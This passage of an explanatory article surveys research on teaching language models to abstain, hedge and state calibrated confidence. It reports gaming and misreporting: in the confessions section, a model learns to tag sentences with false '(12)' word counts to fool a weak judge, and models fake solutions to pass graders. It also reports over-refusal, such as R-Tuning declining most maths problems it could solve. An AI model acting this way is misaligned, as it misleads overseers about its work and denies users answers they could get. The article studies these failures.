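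The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, often without one or both of those needed, as can happen when a search fails. The table compares the results on similar questions with averages over six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. A lower ECE is better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

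| Training | Similar: right | Similar: ECE | Similar: AUROC | New: right | New: ECE | New: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

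On questions similar to those in training, the confidence reward lowered accuracy by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. The model also got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so it hadn't simply learned to state its average accuracy. On new subjects, its stated confidence was still typically about 20 percentage points off. It also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

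During training, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write the same analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward reached 0.09 without any analysis.

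### When a model learns to decline everything

Rewarding a model for declining can also teach it to stop trying. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small neural network navigating a maze. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for returning to a nearby safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. By the threshold formula, the network should try for the goal whenever its chance of success exceeds 40%. Under two standard training methods, it soon chose the safe square every time.

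Early in training, the network rarely succeeds, so going to the safe square earns more reward on average. Once it goes there nearly every time, almost all attempts earn the same reward, which leaves few differences in reward to learn from. With one of the methods, this happened at every tested safe-square reward of 0.3 or more. At 0.1, the network almost never used the safe square.

The researchers' alternative, GracefulRL, changes what training maximises. For a task with a success probability $p_S$, an error probability $p_E$ and a reward $c$ for declining, the objective is

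$$J=(1-c)\ln p_S + c\,\ln(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so a model that never succeeds gets the worst possible score. At $c = 0.4$, raising success from 1% to 2% by declining slightly less often adds about 35 times as much to $J$ as raising it from 50% to 51%. Average reward, the usual objective, increases by the same amount in both cases.

The threshold $c$ still affects how often the model should attempt a problem. Suppose a model succeeds on a share $q$ of its attempts at a problem and can choose only how often to attempt it. $J is highest if the model always attempts problems with $q$ of at least $c$ and attempts the others a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, that is 22% of the time, so the model still gets some practice on problems it mostly fails.

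Arora and colleagues used this objective to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. A single model learned five levels of caution, each with its own value of $c$ and instruction. At $c = 0$ the model was told to always attempt an answer, and at $c = 0.8$ to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of the problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

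These figures imply that the cautious setting solved at most 17.8% of the problems and declined at least 73%. At least a third of its answers were wrong, even though a value of 0.8 means answering only when more than 80% sure. The model had become much better at declining, but it still judged its chances of being right poorly.

The model's written reasoning often included an explicit decision to stop. In one case it wrote that it wasn't confident of solving the problem by hand, then answered "I don't know". A model trained only for success wrote in its reasoning that it would guess 1, then answered 1, so a user who saw only the final answer couldn't have told that it was a guess.

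Arora and colleagues also tried Minesweeper, in which one wrong move ends the game. When trained with a reward for success alone, the model cleared 67.4% of the boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. When it also earned half a point for surviving without finishing, it cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. They suggest that careful play leads to positions from which the model can more easily finish. They haven't tested coding agents or other long tasks.

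### Training the model or selecting its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers before the user sees them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compared this approach with prompting and reinforcement learning on one model, Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right was above $\tau$.

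Their learned selector works as follows:

1. The original model writes four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and a program marks them right or wrong.
2. A small add-on to the model learns from these 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer is right.
3. The researchers adjust the predictions on 500 other questions so that they match the actual share of right answers.
4. For a new question, the system shows the model's answer only if the predicted probability is above $\tau$, and otherwise replies "IDK".

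A simpler filter skipped the second step and used the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, adjusted in the same way. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Training did not use the second set of questions, NQ-Open. The score is the average points per question, and the reinforcement learning row shows the best of four versions.

| Method | Trivia: score | Trivia: answered | Trivia: answers wrong | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers wrong |
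|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always declining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Prompting alone did badly, as it had when Kalai and colleagues told larger models about a penalty for errors. On trivia, the system answered more questions and made fewer errors with the selector than with the simple filter. The difference was greatest at the 85% threshold, where the filter released two of 2,000 answers and the selector released about 21%. Fitting the filter to the selector's 8,000 examples didn't improve it, so the selector must have learned more about the answers than how to rescale the old estimate.

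Each run used only 504 questions, and outcomes varied widely between repetitions, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is inferior. In the group's earlier experiments, a reward that penalised errors clearly beat a right-or-wrong reward for all three models tested. One difficulty is that training needs both answers and abstentions to compare. If every sampled reply to a question is an answer, the penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and doesn't push the model to decline. This is the reverse of the maze problem, in which the network had stopped trying.

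The automatic marking was also too strict. A person reviewed 150 replies, with suggestions from ChatGPT, and accepted 40 that the program had marked as wrong. Correcting these marks barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia.

### Confessions

Answers to factual questions are easy to grade, but a report on a long task may contain many claims that a grader can't check. OpenAI has tried to reward honesty about such work separately from the work itself. It announced this method, called confessions, as a proof of concept in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025).

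After the model answers, it is prompted to write a report that lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model scores the report for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task and admits it therefore keeps its reward for the answer and earns another for the report.

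In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, faking earns more reward on average. But in the report, the model can show exactly how it cheated. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average, even if a false report would fool the judge half the time.

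In one experiment, the model had to write letters in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to add "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge scored them.

Barak and colleagues found that models are less likely to confess to a failure when it results from confusion than when it is intentional. Confessions should therefore help more with false claims that work is finished than with mistaken facts, since a model that repeats a misconception has no cheating to report. The confession is also separate from the answer, so it warns users only if the product shows it to them or acts on it.

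### Search, confidence displays and written rules

Search is the most obvious product change because it can supply a missing fact. It doesn't reliably make a model more careful, though. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieved documents on four sets of questions, with these average results in per cent:

| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
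| Before training | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Before training | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Before TruthRL training, Llama gave more right answers with the retrieved documents but no fewer wrong ones, because it abstained less often. Qwen2.5-7B also gave more right answers with the documents, but its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. After TruthRL training, the documents helped Llama replace abstentions with right answers.

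An app could also display a confidence level beside each answer instead of withholding the doubtful ones, so users would still see the right answers that a filter hides. But a percentage implies a precision that current methods lack outside their training subjects. With an average error of about 20 points, as in Damani and colleagues' tests on new subjects, an answer marked "80%" could easily have only a 60% chance of being right. A coarse label such as "check this" would be easier to justify. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, three levels of wording matched to the model's confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

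Developers also write down how their models should handle doubt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" among the Spec's guideline-level rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users or developers can override guideline-level defaults. A company building a product on the model could therefore ask for confident answers.

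In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic treats admitting limits as part of honesty. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". This rules out both hedging every answer and never hedging. Anthropic also counts giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

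Such rules give developers a standard to train and test against, but models don't always follow them. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, but Claude Mythos 5, released that June, still sometimes invented material that was missing from the prompt.

### Over-abstention

Any method that makes a model decline more questions can also make it decline some it would have answered correctly. The table shows how many such questions there were per hundred in four of the comparisons, calculated from the published results.

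| Change | Questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning instead of no further training | School mathematics | 80.6 | 9.9 |
| Reward of 0 for declining instead of −1 | Facts, with documents | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| GracefulRL's most cautious setting instead of its boldest | Competition mathematics | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Learned selector instead of a prompt | Trivia | 18.9 | 29.6 |

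The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because a model that fails most problems has many more errors to avoid than one that solves most of them. But the first row shows a clear failure. Wei and colleagues used this version of R-Tuning to train a model on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model declined 91.3% of the problems, although it had solved 83.0% of them before this training. It had probably learned to decline questions that looked unfamiliar, whether or not it could answer them.

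TruthRL, trained on the same factual questions, declined to answer only 2.7% of these problems and solved 84.6%. The risk of over-abstention therefore depends on the method and setting, and developers can detect it by testing a model on questions it could answer before the training. A model can also hedge instead of declining, which is the approach Yona and colleagues favour.

### New subjects and extra computation

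The mathematics result also shows a method failing to transfer, and milder failures are common. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on questions like those in its training and 0.21 on others. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector scored below a program that always declines, even though NQ-Open, like trivia, consists of short factual questions. A developer who tests a method only on questions like those in its training will overestimate how well it works.

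Some evidence suggests that the effects of training transfer to other subjects. Arora and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, then tested it on AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions cover subjects from medicine to geography. The model's $F_1$ score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A standard instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues call these results "hints" of generalisation. Damani and colleagues also achieved better calibration on new subjects than ordinary training did, though the remaining error was large. Training on a wider mix of questions would probably help further, as it did with probes of a model's internal state.

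Both methods require extra computation. On questions similar to its training data, Damani and colleagues' model wrote an average of 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving out the analysis of uncertainty reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.03 to 0.09, which may be worthwhile for a busy service. Terven and colleagues' selector took about 38 minutes to train, compared with roughly two hours for each reinforcement learning run, but it adds a scoring step to every answer. Once in use, either method should need less computation than sampling ten answers to see whether they agree.

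### Whether users would leave

A company might still reject these methods for commercial reasons. Someone comparing two assistants sees at once when one declines to answer, but has to check the other's answer to learn that it is wrong. The assistant that guesses can therefore seem more capable, and people may switch to it. The experiments above measured answers, not whether people kept using a product, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

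The results suggest that how often a model declines depends heavily on what people ask. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL declined 45% of the hard factual questions in CRAG, while the TruthRL model tested on school mathematics declined fewer than 3% of the problems. Someone who asks mostly ordinary questions would seldom see a selective model decline, but would have good reason to stop using a model that declined nine out of ten problems it could solve.

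People also accept some signs of doubt. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, they usually preferred the answers from the more detailed hedging prompts. But they were judging individual answers, and someone who needs a quick reply may feel differently about an assistant they use all day. Google seems to accept the risk of frustrating such users, since its Gemini 4 Carbon fully answers no more than about two-thirds of the hard questions in AA-Omniscience.

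Letting users set how cautious a model is would avoid forcing one policy on everyone. Arora and colleagues' model can be adjusted with a short instruction, and a selector needs only a different threshold. A pharmacist could ask for answers only above 95% confidence, while someone collecting ideas for a quiz could accept anything above 30%. But most people will never change the setting, so the company still has to decide how often the assistant guesses by default.
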